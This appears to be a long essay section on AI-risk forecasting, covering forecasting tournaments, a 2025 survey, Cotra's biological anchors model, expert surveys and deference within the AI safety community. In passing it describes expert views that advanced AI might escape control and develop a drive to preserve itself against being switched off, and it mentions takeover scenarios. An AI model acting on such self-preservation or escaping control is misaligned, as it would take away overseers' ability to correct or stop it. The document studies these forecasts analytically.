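Readers defended both methods in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration. One argued that the concerned have to rely on theory because nobody has built an AI more intelligent than people. This reader said that anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that needing an explanation doesn't make it more likely to be true. In the second reader's view, long arguments about the future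 are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. The same reader thought that AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased than the superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while the superforecasters had little to lose by moving to 2%.

I don't think this settles the matter in the superforecasters' favor. Their records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, and a base rate is only useful if we know which past events to compare AI with. Other forecasters with strong records gave higher estimates. A commenter on the tournament's announcement cites Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, but warns that this is a small sample and that community ties may affect it. Several of the concerned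 participants also had good public records on short-range questions. Forecasters with good records therefore don't reliably give low estimates, and nobody has yet tested either method on forecasts of this length.

### Selection, influence or argument

Members of each side in the 2023 project agreed with one another partly because the organisers had selected them for their views. Every sceptic had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and the organisers expected every concerned participant to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Agreement within either group is therefore no evidence that its members had influenced one another or that their arguments were good.

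Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants, and others came from the wider effective altruism community. This was a sensible way to find people who could present the case for concern well, but it made the group a poor sample of AI experts. Open Philanthropy's staff also suggested reading for the sceptics. The sceptics had a background in common too, since nine of the eleven were superforecasters, who had earned that title in similar tournaments, and all eleven had already spent months on these questions in 2022.

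The organisers of the 2022 tournament chose participants for their expertise or forecasting record, so agreement within the groups is more informative. Selection still affected the makeup of the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually concerned about extinction.

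Influence from before the tournament is harder to measure. McCluskey wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. No longer hearing from such people could affect his views even if he had checked every argument he did hear.

The 22 participants also had real arguments, and what they wrote shows that they differed mainly over causes and predictions rather than moral values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds the same pattern in what prominent optimists and pessimists about AI said on a popular podcast. But the reasons people give aren't always the ones that moved them, as Benson-Tilsen's account of his career shows. The experts and superforecasters already disagreed before the organisers put them together, so selection and earlier habits of thought probably explain more of the gap than anything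 said during the tournament.

The two groups' views did not move closer after months of paid contact, although they should have if opinions about AI risk spread as easily as choices in an information cascade. This counts against the idea that people who encounter the concerned community's arguments soon adopt its conclusions. It is weaker evidence about newcomers to the field, because the participants already had settled views, which students joining a university group often lack.

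We would also expect this lack of convergence if people relied heavily on their own group. In DeGroot's model, two groups that average only among themselves settle on two different numbers, whatever their size. But independent thinkers with very different starting points could fail to converge too. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, equivalent to nearly eight independent favourable tests of the kind in the cascade example.

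The 2023 forecasts contain one hint that members of a group did not change their estimates independently. All six concerned participants who changed their estimates lowered them. If each had independently been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Three of them cited the same political developments, so shared news may explain the pattern better than copying.

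## AI forecasts checked against what happened

The experts and superforecasters who couldn't agree about 2100 also made forecasts for the next two or three years. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved. These questions concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

### What the 2022 tournament missed

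On four questions about AI, both groups had thought the eventual outcome was unlikely. Three of the questions were about scores on *benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing AI systems.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
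| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed all four outcomes, so the misses are not four separate pieces of evidence. If we multiplied the superforecasters' probabilities as though the outcomes were independent, we would conclude that they gave all four together a chance of about 3 in 100,000. It is fairer to count the misses as something closer to one surprise, to which the superforecasters gave one chance in ten and the experts one in four. Even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised like that. On this reading, the results favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which is only slightly stronger evidence than one private test in the cascade example.

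Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, so they did better on AI but worse on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own field. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

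The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of a group to roughly its top sixth. Taking the median cancelled much of the random error but not the bias that forecasters shared, so the tournament's medians were more accurate than most individual forecasts but still underestimated AI.

Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The participants' median forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there is no evidence that they beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

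The more accurate forecasters didn't agree about the long-term risks, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. We therefore can't use the accuracy scores to decide whether to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% for extinction by AI. This is not very surprising, because skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging AI.

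More questions will resolve in 2030, but they may not settle much either. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The respondents to a survey about 2025 were closer to typical AI safety researchers than either group in the tournament was. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, about three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than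 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Many AI safety researchers hold similar views.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
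| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks, too high on one and clearly too low on Cybench. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. These results do not fit the suspicion that people who worry about AI exaggerate what it can do, though respondents did overestimate how much the public would worry.

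The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because early forecasts were typically too low and later ones too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Because respondents could all read the same announcement, their errors could change direction together without anyone copying anyone else.

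The error in the revenue forecast came partly from the survey form, which gave the companies' combined revenue at the time as $4.7 billion. The figure for OpenAI was four months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the number on the form. The same growth from the correct total would have given about $22 billion. The median was too low by a factor of 1.9. The outdated starting point accounts for a factor of about 1.36 and the underestimate of growth for about 1.4, so each contributed roughly half of the error.

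This breakdown assumes that people multiplied the baseline the survey gave them. Cotra, who came third in the survey, seems to have done so. She forecast $17 billion and later concluded that she must have multiplied the baseline by a growth rate that seemed reasonable. An average of the 421 people's forecasts would have included the same outdated figure many times.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer, so these respondents judged their uncertainty quite well overall, but on the revenue question only 58% of ranges did. An average over many questions can hide one that a large part of the group gets wrong together.

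As in the tournament, short-run accuracy was little help in choosing between views of the future. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups could still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

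AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff, who expect very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but they cover only the staff who agreed to be named. All three overestimated progress on at least one benchmark.

### The results so far for 2026

The same organisations ran another survey for 2026, which closed in January. It can't be scored in full until the year ends, but AI has already passed many of the forecasts for December.

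Of the groups in Todd's October 2026 review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd suggests that their predictions for the next six months were about right for the next six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts for 2026 were far too low. As a member of a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of the experts, superforecasters and public on the panel. AI had scored 53% a year before that deadline.

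The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. The researchers in the survey had published at leading conferences, and few of them can have taken their date from the AI safety forums.

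Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number between the two trends. Suppose the old trend leads to a score of 20% and the new one to 40%. Someone who thinks them equally likely can sensibly say 30%. A thousand people who reason this way will all be ten points too low if the faster trend continues and ten points too high if it doesn't. Their errors are perfectly correlated, even though each person made a reasonable guess without copying anyone.

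Some AI safety researchers made the same kind of mistake by underestimating AI progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), on software engineering, raised its writer's forecast for progress in 2026 from a bit slower than in 2025 to a good deal faster. Cotra's January forecasts also look too low. She expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath by December, and thought it probably still wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three companies in December was $110 billion, but two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already reached $100 billion by July.

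Others in the field expected faster progress than occurred. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the rapid-takeover scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment, calculated that the scenario's takeoff would come slightly late, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

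Todd's review is not a controlled comparison. He chose which forecasts to include, several depend on the same trend, and he had already argued publicly that advanced AI might come by 2030. But he counts his own misses, and the tournament's results support the same conclusion. Forecasters outside the AI safety community have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, while those inside it have made both errors.

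### How the biological anchors model worked

The best-documented error by an AI safety researcher dates from 2020, when Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The resulting report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), is usually known as "biological anchors". It gave a median date in the early 2050s for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten, judges that this date is no longer plausible but that much of the model has held up well.

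Cotra started by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She based the estimate on several comparisons with biology, or "anchors." One was the computing power of a human brain, adjusted for how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She also reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

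She then estimated how fast the world was closing the gap. Companies spend more on training each year, each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Multiplying these three rates gives the yearly growth in *effective compute*. If that growth is constant, then

years to wait = log₁₀(computation needed ÷ computation available) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

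The retrospective describes the gap in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. It says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas later data from Epoch AI show 10.7-fold growth. At 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 22 years (12/log₁₀ 3.6), until 2042. At 10.7-fold, it takes about 12 years, until 2032.

Cotra's full model gives a later median than this simple sum because it spreads probability over many possible requirements, some far higher. But the sum shows why the growth rate mattered much more than the anchors, which attracted much of the criticism. If the computation needed were ten times greater, the wait would lengthen by only 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate and by about one year at the actual rate. According to the retrospective, throwing out every anchor except the most plausible one hardly changes the answer.

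### One paper and one adjustment

Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. Her main error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The later figure is about 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The last one needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet. From this data, they estimated that the computation required halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 68% a year.

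Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined image test but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She assumed slower progress, but warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

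The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the big efficiency gains for matching a 2012 system, which was an easy task, but many more remained to be found at the frontier.

We can use the simple formula to separate the paper's contribution from Cotra's. If growth is 3.6 and algorithms account for a factor of 1.3, everything else accounts for a factor of about 2.8.

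| Assumption about algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| The later figure, 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 3-fold, with growth in spending and hardware also corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

If Cotra had used the published figure unadjusted, she would have removed four of the ten years of error. If she had adjusted it upwards by the same proportion, the wait would have been about 15 years. So most of the error in the algorithm figure came from the evidence, but her judgment about which way to adjust the published figure also mattered a good deal.

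In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. This brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson also greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. When John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

Davidson's date of 2043 and Cotra's later median of about 2040 are not independent either. Cotra gave that median in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), along with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Davidson had built on Cotra's model. According to a passage by Scott Alexander, reproduced on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, she then changed her views partly because she found Davidson's work convincing.

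### Who used the report and who objected

The report's first reader was Open Philanthropy, which probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to an earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The report also reached people through AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a long interview with Cotra on an AI safety podcast, and through summaries of its more than 200 pages, such as Epoch AI's. Forum posts still linked to it in 2026.

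Links and interviews show that people paid attention to the report, but they don't show that people adopted its date. Some of the posts that link to it criticize it, and others use its framework to reach different conclusions. One forum user recalls a 2022 talk in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, credited Cotra's work while arguing that advanced AI was only about ten years away.

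Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors in Cotra's forecast and expected a new kind of AI to make her calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. For example, if existing methods have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2053 and an unrelated method has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but so far the reason is that existing methods improved faster than she expected. The new kind of method he emphasised has not appeared.

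The model's weak point turned out to be its estimate for algorithms, not its assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the whole model rested on the assumption about computation, and he mentioned almost in passing how little research lay behind the estimate for algorithms.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also pointed out that Cotra had entered some of the most important quantities as single numbers rather than ranges, which gave the model too narrow a range of dates. If algorithms could plausibly improve by 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, the simple formula gives a wait of 13 to 22 years. A model that fixes the improvement at 1.3-fold leaves out the shorter waits. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early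 as the median forecast in the current debate.

So there was no unanimous consensus behind the report. In 2022, a reader could find well-argued objections to it by prominent people in the same places as the report.

### Deference, missing data or social pressure?

If people deferred to Cotra, we would expect their forecasts to cluster around hers and to change when hers did. We can't check this because nobody seems to have tracked the same group of researchers before and after they read her report. The report's prominence isn't enough to show that people copied her date. The AI researchers who didn't expect a major mathematical result until 2054 erred in the same direction as she did, and it seems unlikely that many of them were following her.

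The report itself contains clearer evidence of deference. Besides Hernandez and Brown's paper, Cotra knew of one systematic study of progress in algorithms, published by Katja Grace in 2013. Cotra didn't examine it in detail and relied on a summary from a colleague named Paul, presumably Paul Christiano. He thought it implied that the computation required halved every 13 to 36 months, an improvement of 26% to 90% a year. Cotra's 30% is near the bottom of that range. She said she was relying on him, so readers could see where the number came from and look up the study.

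A lack of data explains more of the error. Both studies implied progress far slower than the eventual 200% a year. A hundred careful people building the same model independently from the same evidence would probably all have forecast too late a date. But missing data should also make a forecast less certain, and this forecast's range was too narrow. Cotra said that the figure for algorithms was weak, yet she entered it in her model as a fixed number. Hobbhahn's criticism of that choice of method didn't depend on newer data.

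The third possibility is that social pressure influenced the date. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective suggested that the conclusion may have been "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes". In that case, if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have changed something else until the date sounded respectable again. The commenter accused her of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of dishonesty. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as the general mood, and that she said her changes came largely from thinking and talking with people rather than from events.

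Alexander replied that he had taken this idea more seriously before he looked into the details. He said that only one usable study of algorithms existed, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another number, and that nearly everything else in the model was about right. He also said the date would have been far too late even if she had rounded the figure up. Under the simple formula, rounding up by the same proportion would have removed about seven of the ten years of error, which suggests that this last point is too strong.

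The commenter's other good answer was that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timelines by changing about five things, none of which was simply a higher figure for algorithms. In 2020, she could therefore have reached an earlier date by other reasonable routes. But this only shows that social pressure could have affected the result, not that it did. Her moving in the same direction as the general mood is also weak evidence of social pressure, because she and everyone else were watching the same AI systems improve. She also made her update before the mood changed most, which happened when ChatGPT was released.

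According to the retrospective, Cotra's smaller errors also all pushed the date later, which is suggestive evidence at best for the commenter's hypothesis. If there were three of them, and each was equally likely to go either way, they would all fall on the same side as the large one by chance about one time in eight. A single cause, such as general caution about fast growth, would also produce the same pattern without any social pressure. The commenter conceded that the hypothesis is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". A dated record of what Cotra expected before she built the model, and of any inputs she changed after seeing the result, would allow a much better test than anything in this exchange.

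## What researchers report about agreement and deference in their field

Social pressure is hard to detect in a finished forecast. Another approach is to ask researchers what they believe, where they got their views and how much they follow one another. Surveys measure how far they agree, and first-hand accounts give more evidence of why.

### A survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew various technical terms and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111.

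The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and considered the risk of catastrophe overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Some of these beliefs are logically connected. For example, a system without goals has no motive to stop us switching it off. So the clusters alone don't show that people adopted whole sets of opinions from those around them. The belief that some AIs may have welfare, which doesn't follow from either view, was almost unrelated to the other answers.

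Many of the experts did not know the ideas behind the second view. One is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. According to the abstract, only 21% of participants had heard of it, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

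Participants who knew the idea of instrumental convergence well were less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools (29% agreed, compared with 41% of the others). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation may also run the other way, because people who find the worry silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that concern comes from not knowing how AI works.

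Most participants (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. With a 10% response rate, this figure depends heavily on who chose to reply. If people who agreed were three times as likely to respond, the true share among everyone Field contacted would be about 53%. Field notes that the bias could go in either direction. The wording of the question also matters, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The two figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but reporting only one result could give the opposite impression from reporting only the other.

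Field also tested whether arguments about AI risk would change participants' minds by having each person read one of four short passages, including a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor proxy for years spent on a forum.

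We can learn much less from this survey about AI safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. The published percentages fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. Every average for their group is a multiple of one seventh, so seven of them seem to have rated the statements. Their average agreement that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people, most of them from the same fellowship, might well agree this closely whether they had copied one another, read the same good arguments or joined the fellowship because they already held the view.

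### Company staff and an expert panel

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, compared what Anthropic's employees and American adults expected from AI. Among the staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28%.

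A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the methods. The public sample consisted of 10,980 adults from an online panel, and the pollster weighted their answers to match the population. The staff sample consisted of 1,334 people from every department who answered an internal poll, without weighting. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. Including them lowers the share of the public that expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. A second poll of the public in September gave 44% instead of 39%. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the change, and people who had never met may have been reacting to the same news.

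People at Anthropic use the most advanced models every day, which may give them better evidence. But they also chose to join a company that is trying to build very powerful AI, they hear the same internal discussions, and they may gain financially if it succeeds. Sacher and colleagues found that among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. So the groups seem to differ in what they expect AI to do rather than in how they think it would affect jobs. The staff could have got their expectations from the models or from one another. High expectations aren't in themselves a sign of error, since most groups of forecasters have recently expected too little of AI.

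Most of Anthropic's employees work on things other than safety, and most safety researchers work elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, draws on a wider range of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports three rounds of questions after the panel's launch in June 2025. One round had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. An average over all of them depends on this mix, and the think tank researchers gave 35% of the answers.

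*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Someone who expects the faster research but not the novels has to decide which part of the description matters more. We also can't compare the 23% with the 91% at Anthropic, because the first is an average probability and the second is the share of people who expected a certain ability by 2030. If everyone at the company had thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60% likely, all of them could reasonably have named a date before then, and the share would have been 100% even though nobody was certain.

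### Why the spread of answers doesn't reveal independence

The formula for the variance within a group implies that very different groups can produce the same spread of answers. If 100 researchers' forecasts of some AI milestone have a standard deviation of ten years and their errors are independent, the average is probably within a year or two of the truth. But the standard deviation would also be ten years if each forecast had a standard error of 20 years and the errors had a correlation of 0.75, and the average would then have a standard error of about 17 years. A survey measures the spread but not the correlation, and we need both to work out how reliable the average is.

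Disagreement among researchers doesn't prove that they formed their views independently either. If 50 researchers copy a forecaster who says 2030 and 50 copy one who says 2045, a survey will show an evenly divided field, even though the 100 answers reflect only two judgments.

Asking the same people repeatedly, as the institute's panel does, helps more. If most of a panel changed their answers within weeks of one forecaster's announcement, and nothing else had happened, deference would be the most likely explanation. Nobody seems to have kept such a record when Cotra published the biological anchors report. For earlier periods, we mostly have to rely on what researchers remember and are willing to say.

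### What researchers say about one another

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. According to his introduction, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?*, he looked for varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority, and ease of access. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, was available, though several interviewees criticised MIRI. McLean asked everyone to avoid deferring and give their independent impressions, as far as people can separate these from views they have absorbed.

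He also asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* reports that eight of the 17 called the community too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with universities, where reviewers might catch more errors. Another two thought that researchers with a background in computing and mathematics undervalue other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, said that many treat human values as a fixed list that everyone shares, while social scientists see norms as a product of people's interactions. A whole field could easily share a mistake of this kind, because hardly anyone in it has the training to notice.

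Four interviewees said that people in AI safety don't think enough for themselves and too readily adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship". Jamie Bernardi added that this matters more now that governments listen to the field. The leaders' mistakes could end up in the advice governments receive.

These counts, including the four out of 17, are minimums because McLean didn't put each complaint to everyone. The 13 who didn't raise this one may have agreed with it, disagreed or never thought about it. The question also invited criticism. One reader noticed that the list of mistakes seems to come from two camps complaining about each other, one wanting the field to be less theoretical and less extreme, the other wanting it to be more independent of the AI companies. Another objected that the sample favoured people close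 to those companies and to Open Philanthropy, who tend to be more optimistic than people at places like MIRI.

In the interviews, McLean also found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected, and he thought outsiders would underestimate how divided the field is on important questions. Many interviewees expected the first human-level AI to come from systems like the language models of the time, but fewer thought it would take larger breakthroughs. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common account of how disaster might happen, but some interviewees rejected its assumptions or worried more about a gradual loss of human power.

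Transformer reports that many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work with, live with and date others in the community, and that funders and researchers share a handful of buildings. These ties make cooperation easier. Alex Altair, who recently hired a small research team, said taking on someone he knows is much simpler than vetting a stranger. The ties also affect who sees the work. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But the people they don't already talk to would be the most useful readers for catching shared errors.

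Academic review might not have helped much because, according to Transformer, reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. AI safety researchers cut themselves off from academia partly by choice, but most academics also dismissed alignment as a fringe subject until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of language models, compared academics' wariness to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. One reader of McLean's interviews thought the field still behaves as though the scientific establishment were ignoring it.

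### The argument over deference

*Dangers of deference*, a forum post from September 2022, makes the general case against relying on other people's conclusions. It warns of double counting, and that people who defer to the same sources will have correlated beliefs and leave many promising possibilities unexplored. Someone who adopts a conclusion without its reasons also can't revise it well. For example, a reader who had memorised Cotra's date without understanding her model couldn't update it when better data on algorithms appeared, and had to wait for her to announce a new one. People who intend to defer also have less reason to look for evidence, so the group learns less.

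The post adds that these problems get worse when people choose whom to follow based on how many followers each person already has. Suppose two equally good researchers start with one follower each, and every newcomer picks one of them with probability proportional to that researcher's current following. Every possible split of the newcomers is then equally likely, so there is about a one-in-five chance that one researcher ends up with more than 90% of the followers by luck alone. Later arrivals would naturally take such a following as a sign of better judgment.

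One reader took the post to mean that people should defer less and not be afraid of being wrong. A respondent said this can't work because the world is too complicated for anyone to check most of what they believe, and that it is more useful to know which kinds of deference do harm. The reader answered that "defer less" might be bad advice for most people but good advice for effective altruists, and the respondent agreed that effective altruists are especially deferential. Another commenter suggested deferring by default if a field has 10,000 experts who are 95% sure, but looking at the evidence yourself if it has 100 who are 60% sure. The commenter put many AI safety questions in the second group. This rule is sensible within limits, but agreement among 10,000 experts is weak evidence if most of them copied their views from the rest.

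People who defer still have to choose whom to defer to. One newcomer to the field wrote about feeling unable to improve on forecasters who had spent thousands of hours on AI timelines, and half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's view. The newcomer later rejected this as a way to avoid thinking. But rolling the die would be better for the field than everyone following the most popular forecaster. If everyone rolled and the six forecasters were independent and equally good, the average of everyone's views would be as informative as six judgments instead of one.

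Defenders of the community argue that deference does less damage when it runs in one direction. If students learn from senior researchers, and senior researchers don't treat their students' agreement as new evidence, the two groups can't keep making each other more confident. One commenter who made this point also thought that status works in the community's favour, because junior people gain by learning from their seniors and senior people gain by standing out from one another.

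One-way deference avoids the problem Alice and Bob had, when each took the other's opinion as independent support for their own, but it still allows double counting. In Eyster and Rabin's model, information flows only from earlier speakers to later ones, and the later ones still count the first signals many times. A student who hears the same view from four mentors can make the same mistake if three of them got it from the fourth. However well deference works, the field has no more independent judgments than its senior members can provide, so a survey that also counts their students will exaggerate the number.

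### How much weight should one person's estimate get?

This dispute is sharpest over Yudkowsky. One critic accepted that he has thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone and developed many of the original arguments, but held that his record of dramatic, overconfident predictions at least offsets this. As a young man, for example, he wrongly expected another emerging technology to kill everyone within about a decade. The critic concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. Being first with an idea may even be a warning sign, since people sometimes reach an idea early because they are overconfident.

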